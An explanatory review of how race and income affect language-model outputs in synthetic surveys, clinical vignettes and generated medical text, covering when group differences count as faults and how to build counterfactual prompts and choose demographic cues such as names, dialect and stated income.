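# Racial and income disparities in language-model outputs used for social and health research, and how they are detected

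## How language models are used in social and health research, and what a disparity is

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Social scientists now use these models to answer survey questions in place of people, and health researchers use them to judge clinical cases and write medical documents. In much of this work, the input describes a person, often including their race or income, and changing the description can change the output. A disparity is a difference in a model's outputs between demographic groups. It may be a fault, but it may also reflect a real difference between the groups.

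### From prompt to answer

A language model splits the researcher's text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo 2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The study found that". A model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Developers then train the model further, on examples of instructions with good responses and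 on human preferences, so that it acts as an assistant instead of just continuing text.

The software can pick a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose the prompt describes a person and asks whether that person would accept a vaccine, and the model gives 60% to "likely", 30% to "unsure" and 10% to "unlikely". Out of a hundred runs of the same prompt, about sixty will produce "likely". A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

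Running a model at temperature 0 can exaggerate differences between groups. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 51% for one group and 49% for another, with "no" taking the rest, every run for the first group comes out "yes" and every run for the second comes out "no". A small difference in probability then looks like total disagreement. Some researchers avoid drawing answers altogether. In *Necessary for What?*, an audit of simulated survey answers, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) read the probability of each answer option directly, which is possible with open-weight models, whose internal numbers the developer has published.

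The software computes the random draws from a starting number, the seed, so they are not strictly random. Where the software supports it, the same seed produces the same draws. Even with a fixed seed or a temperature of 0, answers are often not quite repeatable, because graphics chips round numbers as they calculate. The rounding depends on the order of the operations, which depends on what else the chip is processing at that moment. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that the resulting shifts are largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, where the model had more than one plausible option.

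In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor of clinical AI agents at temperature 0, which is the share of answers that change when the identical prompt runs again. Three of the four models run locally gave exactly the same answers each time. The fourth model's answers differed at a rate of 2.7%, and those of a model on a provider's servers at a rate of 2.3%. Some of the services they tested gave no control over sampling. A gap between two groups is hard to interpret without knowing the noise floor.

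### Three research uses

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a described person would. The prompt describes that person in a profile, which includes age, race, income, education and whatever else the researcher chooses. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the demographic backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Study and collected its answers, a method they called silicon sampling. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), silicon sampling accounts for 34% of the papers on language models and surveys that Buskirk and colleagues covered in 2025.

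In a health example, *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making*, Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues (2025) asked four models how likely a person was to get a coronavirus vaccine once one became available. Each prompt gave the person's age, gender, income, race, education and level of worry, and briefly described one of four phases of 2020: the early outbreak, the lockdowns, the summer reopening, or the months of the US election and the first vaccine approvals. Each model produced about 11,500 answers. To reduce randomness, the researchers ran every prompt three times and kept the majority answer.

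More recent work often uses digital twins, which are synthetic respondents whose prompts also include a real survey participant's earlier answers. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, built twins of its own panel members in 2026, but they estimated public opinion poorly, according to Smith (2026) in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*. Firms including Toluna and Qualtrics still sell synthetic panels, according to Wang and colleagues. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), which is critical of the method, reports multiple startups and hundreds of research papers on it. Much of the method's appeal is its lower cost. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Ambuj Tewari published by AM 920 The Answer.

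Health researchers also give models vignettes, which are short written cases, and ask for a judgement on each. For *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) wrote six cases of acute pain, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone, a sickle cell crisis and a migraine. Each case gave the patient's history, vital signs and visible behaviour, such as pacing or lying still in a dark room. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioids. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and the rest of the text was identical.

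The demographic cue is the part of a prompt that signals the group. Young and Matthews stated the patient's race and sex explicitly in some prompts and gave only the patient's name in others. Two prompts that are identical except for the cue form a counterfactual pair. If the answers to the two prompts differ by more than the noise floor, the cue is the only part of the prompt that can account for the difference.

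Researchers use language models to write text as well as to make judgements. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies in which models drafted discharge instructions, rewrote radiology reports in simpler language, invented patient cases and generated artificial mental-health data, among other tasks. In one of these studies, Hanna and colleagues took 100 anonymised encounters with HIV patients and gave each to ChatGPT four times, changing only the patient's race or ethnicity. Such an experiment produces paragraphs rather than survey answers or pain scores, so a disparity can appear in their tone or in how hard they are to read. Hanna and colleagues therefore scored each text for sentiment, subjectivity and reading ease before comparing the groups.

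### Why race and income

The concern about race begins with how clinicians treat patients. In the United States, racial and ethnic minority patients receive less treatment for pain than non-Hispanic White patients do. Young and Matthews review the evidence, which includes a meta-analysis of twenty years of American studies and covers cancer pain, chronic pain, pain after surgery and emergency care. Emergency departments began to prescribe more opioids after quality campaigns in the late 1990s, but White patients were still the most likely to receive them. Pain treatment is especially prone to such disparities because pain has no objective marker. Clinicians have to interpret what patients report and do, and their beliefs affect that interpretation. Hoffman and colleagues found that half of a sample of White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between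 Black and White people, and that those who held them rated a Black patient's pain lower.

A model could pick up the pattern from text. Clinicians who undertreat a group leave traces of it in what they write, and writing by lay people contains assumptions of its own. As Barolo explains, patterns that are common in the training text become common in the output. There is some direct evidence that this can happen with pain. Researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on a set of clinical cases called Q-Pain and found differences in treatment between groups defined by race and gender. But those models came before the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and Young and Matthews take the result to show only that a model can learn the disparity from text, not that current systems have it. That seems right, and it is a reason to test current models, though the tests may find no disparity.

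Income has been studied less than race. Of the 24 studies that Omar and colleagues reviewed, eleven examined race or ethnicity and only two examined socioeconomic status. In one of those two, Xie and colleagues used a model to extract seizure patients' outcomes from medical records, and found worse outcomes for patients with public insurance and those from poorer postcodes. This alone doesn't show that the model was biased, since poorer patients may in fact have fared worse. Similarly, income and education correlate with real people's willingness to accept a vaccine, as Khaokaew and colleagues point out, so a synthetic population in which income made no difference would be suspect.

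These distortions matter for research, as well as for patients and AI companies' customers, because a study can report them as findings about people. Suppose a health department uses a model to simulate 10,000 residents for planning a vaccination campaign, and the model links low income to refusal more strongly than real life does. The report will show a large income gap in refusal, and readers will not be able to tell from its tables that the gap came from the training text. The department may then send its outreach workers to the wrong neighbourhoods.

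Models can exaggerate differences between groups or understate them. Pew's twins tended to exaggerate differences between subgroups, as Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, whereas the models that Wang and colleagues tested made groups look more alike than they are, an error known as flattening. In clinical work, a biased model could also affect more patients than a prejudiced doctor. A doctor sees a limited number of patients, and colleagues who judge differently may notice the prejudice, but a single model used in many hospitals would apply the same tendency everywhere, leaving less variation that could reveal it.

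### Internal and external comparison

Researchers can look for such distortions in two ways. An internal comparison checks a model's outputs for one group against its outputs for another, without outside data. An external comparison checks the outputs against data about real people.

In a hypothetical survey, a language model simulates answers to a yes-or-no question for two groups of equal size. The synthetic respondents say yes 70% of the time in group A and 50% in group B, while real people say yes 60% of the time in both groups. The internal comparison shows a disparity of 20 percentage points. The external comparison shows that the model is 10 points too high for group A and 10 points too low for group B, so its errors account for the whole disparity. A researcher who checked only the overall average would miss these errors, because it is 60% in both the simulation and reality. If real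 people instead said yes 70% of the time in group A and 50% in group B, the model would be exactly right, but the internal comparison would still show a 20-point disparity because it doesn't use data from real people.

Studies use the word "bias" in two senses. Omar and colleagues define demographic bias as systematic variation in a model's outputs by characteristics such as gender, race or age, which researchers can detect by comparing the model's outputs across groups. Khaokaew and colleagues use the word only for a departure from real-world trends, and say explicitly that a difference between groups is not enough. A model that perfectly reproduced a real difference would be biased under the first definition but not the second. Counts of "biased" models may therefore not be comparable across studies that use different definitions.

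Researchers run the internal comparison, though it is less informative than the external one, mostly because they have no human data to compare against. They usually use a synthetic survey to ask something that nobody has asked yet, and Wang and colleagues concede that they could check their models against people only because people had already answered the same questions. An internal comparison requires a questionnaire, a set of profiles and access to a model. A researcher can run it in an afternoon, before any survey has gone into the field, and can repeat it whenever the provider updates the model.

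Even when outside data exist, they may not suit the study. Khaokaew and colleagues wanted to follow vaccine attitudes throughout 2020. The Household Pulse Survey had no vaccine responses before 2021, so they relied on a single source, the Understanding America Study, a panel run from the University of Southern California. A survey of real people has sampling error too, so they call treating the panel as the truth a necessary simplification.

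The fit is even worse for vignettes. Young and Matthews invented their six patients, so no hospital has a record of how those patients fared, and no two real patients differ only in race. To get a human benchmark, a researcher would have to recruit clinicians to judge the same vignettes, and their judgements might well contain the same disparity that prompted the audit.

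## Deciding which differences between groups are faults

Before measuring the gap between two groups, an auditor has to decide whether there should be one, and if so how large. The auditor cannot learn this from the measurements. If a model recommends a drug for 70% of White patients and 60% of Black patients, the gap is a fault if the patients are otherwise alike, but it may be right if the groups differ in something that affects how the drug works. The usual measures give their best score when the groups' results are identical, so an auditor who uses them without making this decision is assuming that there should be no gap.

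### The case for equality

Those who want equal outputs start from the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in clinical evaluation, cites this principle as the reason for tests that change only a patient's demographics. Changing only a label such as race doesn't make the patient more or less ill, so it should not change the model's judgement. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) extends the requirement to the model's reasoning, which should also stay the same when only the patient's pronouns change.

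It is hard to dispute that a difference between groups is a fault when everyone agrees on the right answer. Every patient in the Q-Pain cases should receive pain medication, so if a model's decision changes with race, at least one of its decisions is wrong. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), which tests a way of reducing models' reliance on race, uses the cases for this reason. But it warns against demographic parity, a rule that the rate of positive decisions must be the same for every group. Suppose 30% of patients in one group and 20% in another have severe pain. A model that treats every severe case alike will prescribe more often to the first group, and it could only equalise the rates by undertreating some patients or overtreating others. Decisions should instead be equal within counterfactual pairs, in which the patient's race changes but the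 clinical facts do not.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, apply the standard to the person asking the question. They told models that the user had one of 18 identities, such as being Hindu, a teenager or unemployed, and then asked questions that have the same right answer for everybody. On a test of factual accuracy, the scores of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, differed by up to 3.8% between identities. Yet a classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell true answers from false ones 86–87% of the time, whichever identity the prompt gave. The researchers conclude that the model has the same knowledge available for every user, but that the identity affects which answer it gives.

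Their remedy is to have a language model delete any identity term that doesn't change the information the question calls for. The main model then answers the cleaned question, and an optional last step adapts the tone to the user. Across four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, this cut the variation between identities by 77% on average. But the method depends on judging relevance correctly. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of 500 rewritten questions, but in one of the errors, the model removed the word "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Relevance is often much harder to judge in medicine.

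### The case for realistic difference

In a simulated survey, a model can be wrong to give the same answer for two groups. If 40% of one group and 60% of another would refuse a vaccine, a model that gives 50% for both misestimates both. A synthetic respondent's profile contains only a few facts, so race or income also carries information about what the profile leaves out, such as where the person lives and how doctors have treated them. An experienced pollster would make different guesses about two profiles that differ only in race, and it is reasonable to want a model to do the same. A clinical vignette can state the relevant facts directly, so race or income adds much less information.

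Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has mostly overlooked cases in which groups should be treated differently. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. One reason they give is that it is easy to swap the group in a prompt and check whether the output changes. They use the term "difference awareness" for the neglected ability to recognise differences between groups where those differences matter.

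To measure it, they built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In every benchmark, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them alike. Four benchmarks are descriptive, with factual questions such as which racial group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020. The other four are normative, with questions whose answers depend on values, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or White Americans as management analysts. Researchers with different values can leave out the normative benchmarks.

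The first score, DiffAware, measures how often the model picks the right group when a question calls for a distinction. A model that does so on 600 of 1,000 such questions scores 0.6. The second score, CtxtAware, is the number of correct distinctions divided by the total of correct and unwarranted ones. If the same model also picks out a group on 200 of the 1,000 questions where it should have treated the groups alike, its CtxtAware score is 600 / (600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that drew a distinction on all 2,000 questions, and always the right one where one was due, would score 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

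Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores, but not higher DiffAware scores. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. For example, a model that correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was after being told to be fair.

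Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, doubt that models lack this ability. They suggest that models use equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to decide in one step whether a difference matters and what follows from it. They had ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether the groups should differ and then answer. On the four normative benchmarks, this method produced the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. But even when the researchers supplied the correct decision for the first step, the final answers sometimes failed to improve or got worse.

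This work supports the principle of realistic difference, but it is less useful as a test for health research. Wang, Phan and colleagues say that their questions leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently. The questions also test only whether a model picks the right group, whereas a simulated survey must also get the size of the difference right.

### Ancestry and race in medicine

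The epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause a rare skin reaction whose most severe form kills up to half of the patients who get it. Carriers of the gene variant HLA-B*15:02 are at much higher risk. *Carbamazepine Therapy and HLA Genotype* (Dean, 2015) reports that more than 15% of people in Hong Kong and Thailand carry the variant, compared with 2–4% of South Asians and less than 1% of people in Japan and Korea. It is largely absent in people without Asian ancestry. The US drug label therefore recommends a genetic test for patients with ancestry in the affected populations. A model that recommends the test for a Thai patient but not for an otherwise identical White patient is following the label, but a model that recommends it for every "Asian" patient is using too coarse a category.

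Ancestry is useful here only until the patient's gene has been tested. Once a vignette includes the test result, ancestry should make no difference to whether the model recommends the drug. *Carbamazepine*, a UK Clinical Pharmacy Association guide last reviewed in April 2026, reports that a UK national centre for drug genetics recommends testing every patient who is new to the drug, whatever their ancestry. The drug's official British product information still singles out people of Han Chinese or Thai origin for testing. Whether a difference in a model's output is a fault can therefore depend on which authority's guidance is used to judge it.

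The evidence used to justify a difference can also become outdated. Doctors used to estimate kidney function with an equation that gave Black patients a result about 16% higher than White patients with the same age, sex and blood test result. Medical societies have since rejected this adjustment. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three older models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 invented patients. The estimates for Black patients were higher by 15.3% with GPT-4, 22.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. An auditor following a 2009 guideline would have accepted GPT-4's difference because it was close to the old adjustment.

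Removing race from an equation doesn't remove the assumptions about it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) show this for lung function in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*. Doctors compare how much air a patient can breathe out with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Suppose the old, race-specific equations gave an expected value of 3.5 litres for a White patient and 3.0 for a Black patient. The new equation, which is the same for everyone, raises the Black patient's expected value to 3.31 litres, about 62% of the way to the White patient's old value. In effect, it treats 62% of the gap as due to harmful exposures, such as pollution, and the rest as normal. If the true share is higher, the equation will still miss disease in Black patients. Adibi and Sadatsafavi also report that two medical societies kept race in their calculators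 for chest surgery and fracture risk, because removing it reduced accuracy in a way the societies considered unfair to underserved populations.

The US National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) advises researchers never to treat race as a biological category or as the cause of an individual's health outcome. Because leaving race out can also have drawbacks, it advises them to decide case by case whether to use it and to document their reasons. For an auditor, this means that a racial difference in a clinical answer needs support from evidence about the particular condition, not just a general belief that the groups differ.

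### Income as a constraint on treatment

Income doesn't change how dangerous a symptom is, but it can determine which treatment a patient can get. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same case: two weeks of constant headache with blurred vision and nausea, which can indicate dangerous pressure inside the skull. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room for 73% of patients living in public housing, but only 23% of those living in one of the city's "nicer postcodes". Its average severity rating was about 8 out of 10 for both groups. When the prompt gave only a ZIP code, the rates were 75.1% for poor areas and 63.7% for rich ones.

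Sending patients from poorer ZIP codes to the emergency room more often has a reasonable defence. American emergency rooms must treat people who cannot pay, and advice to see a specialist next week is useless to someone who cannot get the appointment. Wong accepts this but objects that a ZIP code describes a neighbourhood and not the patient. None of Gemini's 2,100 answers to the ZIP-code prompts mentioned location or income, so a patient could not have known about a false assumption or corrected it. Wong's most persuasive objection is that these symptoms warrant urgent assessment for everyone, so poor patients' lack of access to care cannot justify sending rich patients to the emergency room less often.

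The defence would be stronger if the symptoms were milder, because a clinic visit might then be enough for a patient who could get one. A fair requirement is that the model rates the danger equally, adapts the plan only to constraints the patient has stated, and explains that it is doing so.

### Attitudes on which groups disagree

A simulation should reproduce real disagreements between groups, but auditors may still use measures designed for equality. Khaokaew and colleagues count only departures from real-world trends as bias, yet both of their measures give the best score when all groups answer identically. The disparate impact ratio (DIR) is the lowest group rate divided by the highest, and they read a value near 1 as fair treatment. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart the groups' answers are, and they read a high value as a sign of possible bias.

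Suppose again that 40% of one group and 60% of another would refuse a vaccine. A simulation that reproduced these rates exactly would have a DIR of 0.67 and a JSD of about 0.03, while one that gave 50% for both groups would get perfect scores of 1 and 0. In the study itself, the model Galactica similarly scored best on both measures for race by giving nearly the same answers for every group, although Black people in the real survey were more likely to refuse. Khaokaew and colleagues criticise the models for hiding real differences, but they can see this problem only by comparing the models' answers with the survey. To fit their own definition of bias, they would have to calculate the DIR and JSD for the survey as well and check how closely the model's values match.

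### A rule for each research use

Experts disagree about when answers should differ between groups, so it matters who decides. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), raters read pairs of medical questions that differed only in the person's identity or other context, along with answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2. Health equity experts judged more often than physicians that the ideal answers to a pair would differ. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the bias they reported had no clear relationship to how similar the model's answers were. An auditor should therefore consult more than one kind of expert before anyone has seen the outputs, because people can usually justify a gap they have already seen.

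In a simulated survey, the model's answers should be as accurate for one group as for another. To justify a difference between groups, researchers need a survey in which real people from the same population answered the same or a similar question at about the same time. That survey also shows how large the difference should be. Researchers should choose it in advance, with advice from people who know the groups. Without such a survey, they can report the difference but have no grounds for calling it a fault or a finding.

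A model should by default give the same judgement on both clinical vignettes in a counterfactual pair. A difference is acceptable only if a current guideline for the condition names the group, or if the case states a constraint, such as a lack of insurance. Neither exception applies if the vignette already includes a direct measurement, such as a gene test. Specialists in the condition and health equity experts should decide together whether a difference is acceptable, and the auditor should report separately any vignettes on which they disagree.

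Whether a difference between groups in generated text is a fault depends on whether the model is advising a patient or generating a set of invented patient records. Two patients with the same clinical facts should get advice of the same quality, tone and reading level. Auditors have to read the whole text to check this because, as *Beyond Accuracy* points out, a model can add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle without changing its answer. Under the test used by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a difference is justified if the patient's identity changes the information they need. Patients should help clinicians judge whether a difference is justified, because in the study by Pfohl and colleagues, members of the public reported bias in the model's answers more often than either group of experts did. Invented patient records should reproduce real differences in how common a disease is. Epidemiologists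 who know the data for the population that the records represent should use those data to set the target.

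## Building comparable prompts for different groups

After deciding which differences would be faults, an auditor writes prompts that isolate the effect of race or income. Changing a patient's race in a prompt can easily change something else too, such as how rich the patient seems or how the text is written, and the model may react to that difference rather than to race.

### Writing a counterfactual pair

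The auditor starts with a case, such as a patient with a kidney stone. The case has to be plausible for every group in the audit and should not suggest a particular one. One of Young and Matthews's six cases was a sickle cell crisis, which is far more common in Black patients, so they checked that leaving it out did not change their conclusions.

The case should not give away the answer either. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the four models repeated that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of their answers. A model that copies a number cannot show a disparity, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) reports a similar effect in models' advice about named people, such as how much to offer someone for a car.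 The advice varied with the person's name, but in most scenarios the gap disappeared once the prompt included a relevant figure, such as the car's estimated value. Without such a figure, details such as the make and year sometimes narrowed the gap and sometimes widened it. The prompt should therefore contain exactly the information the model will have in real use.

The auditor then turns the case into a template with a slot for the demographic cue and keeps every other word the same. In the pain audit, the patient line read "Patient: a {age}-year-old {race} {sex}", and a script filled in the slots. The auditor sends each version to the model several times, each time in a new conversation, and uses the same set of seeds for every group. The pain audit used six cases, eight versions of each and five seeds, so each model gave 240 answers.

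Studies usually compare every other group with a single reference group. Young and Matthews compared seven groups with White men, matching answers by case and seed. This is convenient, but all seven comparisons depend on the same reference answers. If a model happens to rate the White man's pain unusually low, the ratings for every other group will look high. Seven differences in the same direction are therefore much weaker evidence than seven independent differences would be.

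### Copied profiles and crossed profiles

A survey profile has more slots to fill than a vignette. One way to fill them is to copy the profiles of real people, as Argyle and colleagues did with election survey participants. These profiles are realistic and together resemble a real population. But race and income are correlated in real populations, so differences between racial groups partly reflect differences in income.

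Suppose a model answers yes for 80% of people with high incomes and 50% of people with low incomes, and ignores race. In the survey that supplied the profiles, 60% of group A and 30% of group B have high incomes. The model therefore answers yes for 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of group A and 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59% of group B. The researcher sees a racial gap of 9 percentage points, even though changing the race on any profile would not change the answer.

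The other way is to cross the attributes, so that every race appears with every income equally often. Half of each group then has a high income, both groups score 65%, and the false gap disappears. A crossed design also shows whether race matters only at some incomes, for example among the poor. The researcher can still estimate rates for the real population by weighting the rate for each combination by its real share of its group, which in this example gives 68% and 59% again. With copied profiles, the researcher can compare people with the same income, but this works badly if the survey included only a handful of high earners from group B.

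Crossing four races, five incomes, four levels of education, six age groups and two sexes produces 960 profiles, before any repeats. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, described each user by only one attribute at a time, because testing every combination of age, gender and race would have taken too much computing. Drawing each attribute at random, independently of the others, takes less computing than full crossing and removes the correlation between attributes on average. Both crossing and random drawing can produce absurd profiles, such as a surgeon who earns $15,000 a year, and the absurdity may affect a model's output. Researchers can drop such combinations, as long as they drop them for every group.

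Auditors can reintroduce confounding when they assign cues to cases. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had models judge job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In a side experiment on the wording of the instructions, their assignment schedule gave each application only certain names, and the applications that received Black names were weaker. As a result, one new wording appeared to produce a large penalty, with Black names averaging 3.01 on a five-point scale and White names 3.43. When the researchers reassigned the names so that each application got the same number from every group, Black names averaged 3.23 and White names 3.17. A table of how often each group appeared with each application would have revealed the problem before they ran the experiment.

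### Choosing the cue

An auditor can state the group outright or signal it through a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation with the model. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether these cues are interchangeable. They began with 501 user questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether something is illegal. The right answer to each question is the same for every race and gender. By varying the symptoms, jobs, cities and cues, they produced 14.8 million prompts for three models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

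They also asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. For two of the models, the table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue in which the model guessed that the user was Black.

| Cue | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | A note that the user is a Black male | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Name | A note that the user's name is Tyrone | 4.7–11.2%, depending on the list of names | 8.6–35.6%, depending on the list of names |
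| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | Previous messages from a Black user | Under 2% | Under 2% |

If an audit signals race only through names and finds no gap, the model may not have inferred the patient's race from them. Leaving race out doesn't make a prompt neutral, because Llama and OLMo predicted that nearly all users were White when prompts contained no racial cue.

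The kind of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue shifted a model's answers from those it gave to the same questions without a cue. The shifts for Black and White users had an average correlation of 0.98 (where 1 is a perfect match) when the kind of cue was the same, compared with only 0.66 for users of the same race when the kind of cue differed.

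As a result, the direction of the racial gap often depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues produced gaps in opposite directions, by more than chance would explain. When the researchers took the direction that most cues agreed on as the standard, an audit with a single cue would have contradicted it 32.4% of the time. The majority may be wrong, and many of the gaps were small. Black and White users usually got nearly equal results when the cue was a name or earlier conversations. But a researcher who reports that a model favours one group should show that the result holds for more than one cue.

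Dialect most often gave results that differed from the majority, and it is also the hardest cue to interpret. Tonneau and colleagues had a language model translate the questions into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and a native speaker checked every translated component. The translation changes the wording of the whole question and lowers its reading level. There was also no equivalent White dialect, so standard English represented White users. OLMo never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than the other models' answers did. Its answers probably changed because of the language itself, not an assumption about race. The gap still matters because a Black patient who writes in this dialect could get different advice, but it does not measure the effect of race alone.

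Weeber and colleagues collected about 10.5 million responses from seven models. Their prompts indicated the user's group through a stated label, a name or an earlier conversation, with two versions of each. One example was a health question whose correct answer does not depend on gender. Gemma 3 27B's answer was no for everyone when users stated their gender, yes only for men when the prompt gave a name, and yes for everyone when the prompt included an earlier conversation. Across the study, explicit cues produced larger differences between groups than subtle ones.

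Many auditors expect the opposite, since developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. Salinas and colleagues used names because GPT-4 often refused to answer when they stated a person's race. Both expectations are plausible, so the safest course is to test a stated label and at least one subtle cue, and to report the results separately. The main cue should be the one the model will receive in real use. For a synthetic respondent, that is a stated label, because researchers write race into the profile. For a chatbot that advises patients, it is more likely to be the patient's name and way of writing.

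### What a name signals

Name cues come from experiments on discrimination by employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used invented applicants because real Black and White applicants may differ in ways that employers see and researchers do not. In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning White-sounding names to half of the résumés and Black-sounding names to the other half. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

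The researchers chose names that were much more common in one group than in the other in Massachusetts birth certificates. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped those that people did not associate with the intended group. Maurice and Jerome, for example, were distinctively Black names in the records, but many people did not perceive them that way. Auditors of language models should likewise check which group a model associates with each name. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) used surnames common among Black Americans, and a model portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris.

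Even a name that everyone recognises can signal class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan gave two reasons to doubt that class explained their results. A better address did not help applicants with Black-sounding names any more than it helped the others, and names given by better-educated mothers did not attract more callbacks. Of the nine Black female names, Aisha had the highest share of mothers who had finished high school but got the fewest callbacks.

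The second argument is weak, because employers do not know these statistics and act on what they assume. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues measured those assumptions in five surveys with 11,530 respondents (*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, 2022). Respondents assumed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White names. When one survey also stated the person's degree, respondents still placed Black names in a lower social class, although the gap was much smaller when the degree was from an Ivy League school.

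Language models learn from text written by people who infer class as well as race from names, so they may well do the same. A difference between a model's outputs for two names could then come from race, class or both. Salinas and colleagues therefore say their audit measures the effect of names, not race. An auditor can partly separate race from class by stating the same income or occupation for both names. If the difference shrinks, assumptions about class were probably part of the cause.

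Individual names also carry their own associations, so each group needs several names. In the résumé experiment, callback rates ranged from 2.2% (Aisha) to 9.6% (Ebony) for Black women's names and from 7.9% (Emily) to 13.1% (Carrie and Kristen) for White women's names. Some of this spread is chance, since each name appeared on only about 200 résumés. But comparing only Emily with Ebony would have suggested that employers preferred Black applicants. The pain audit had a similar problem with one of its two White male names.

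The choice of name list matters much less when an audit uses enough names. Tonneau and colleagues took 50 names for each combination of race and gender from each of three lists. The lists had few names in common, but they shifted the models' answers in almost exactly the same way. However, Gaddis (2017) notes that most Black parents do not give their children racially distinctive first names. An audit based on such names may therefore provide little information about patients whose names do not indicate their race.

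### Signalling income

A prompt can signal income through an amount, an occupation, a type of insurance or a kind of housing. An amount, such as "$25,000 a year", is the most direct signal and is easy to combine with each racial group. Its meaning depends on household size, place and year, so these should be the same in every version. Researchers need at least three amounts to see whether the outputs change steadily with income or only at the extremes.

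Occupation, insurance and housing status are more natural in a medical record than a stated income, but they also convey information other than income. An occupation suggests a level of education and may be medically relevant, since a roofer with back pain is a different case from an accountant with back pain. In the United States, Medicaid insurance suggests a low income, but it also affects which treatments the patient can get. Homelessness makes it harder to store medicine or recover from surgery, so a good doctor might change the plan. A stated income is therefore the better cue for testing whether a model treats poorer people differently for no medical reason.

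Different signals of poverty can produce quite different results. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, but insurance status did not. Similarly, in Wong's triage test, Gemini's recommendations differed far more when the prompt described the patient's housing or neighbourhood than when it gave only a ZIP code.

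An address can signal race as well as income, because American neighbourhoods are often segregated. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore assigned addresses at random within each city, so average neighbourhood income was the same for Black-sounding and White-sounding names, and they could estimate the effect of the address separately. A 10-percentage-point increase in a neighbourhood's share of college graduates raised the callback rate by about half a percentage point.

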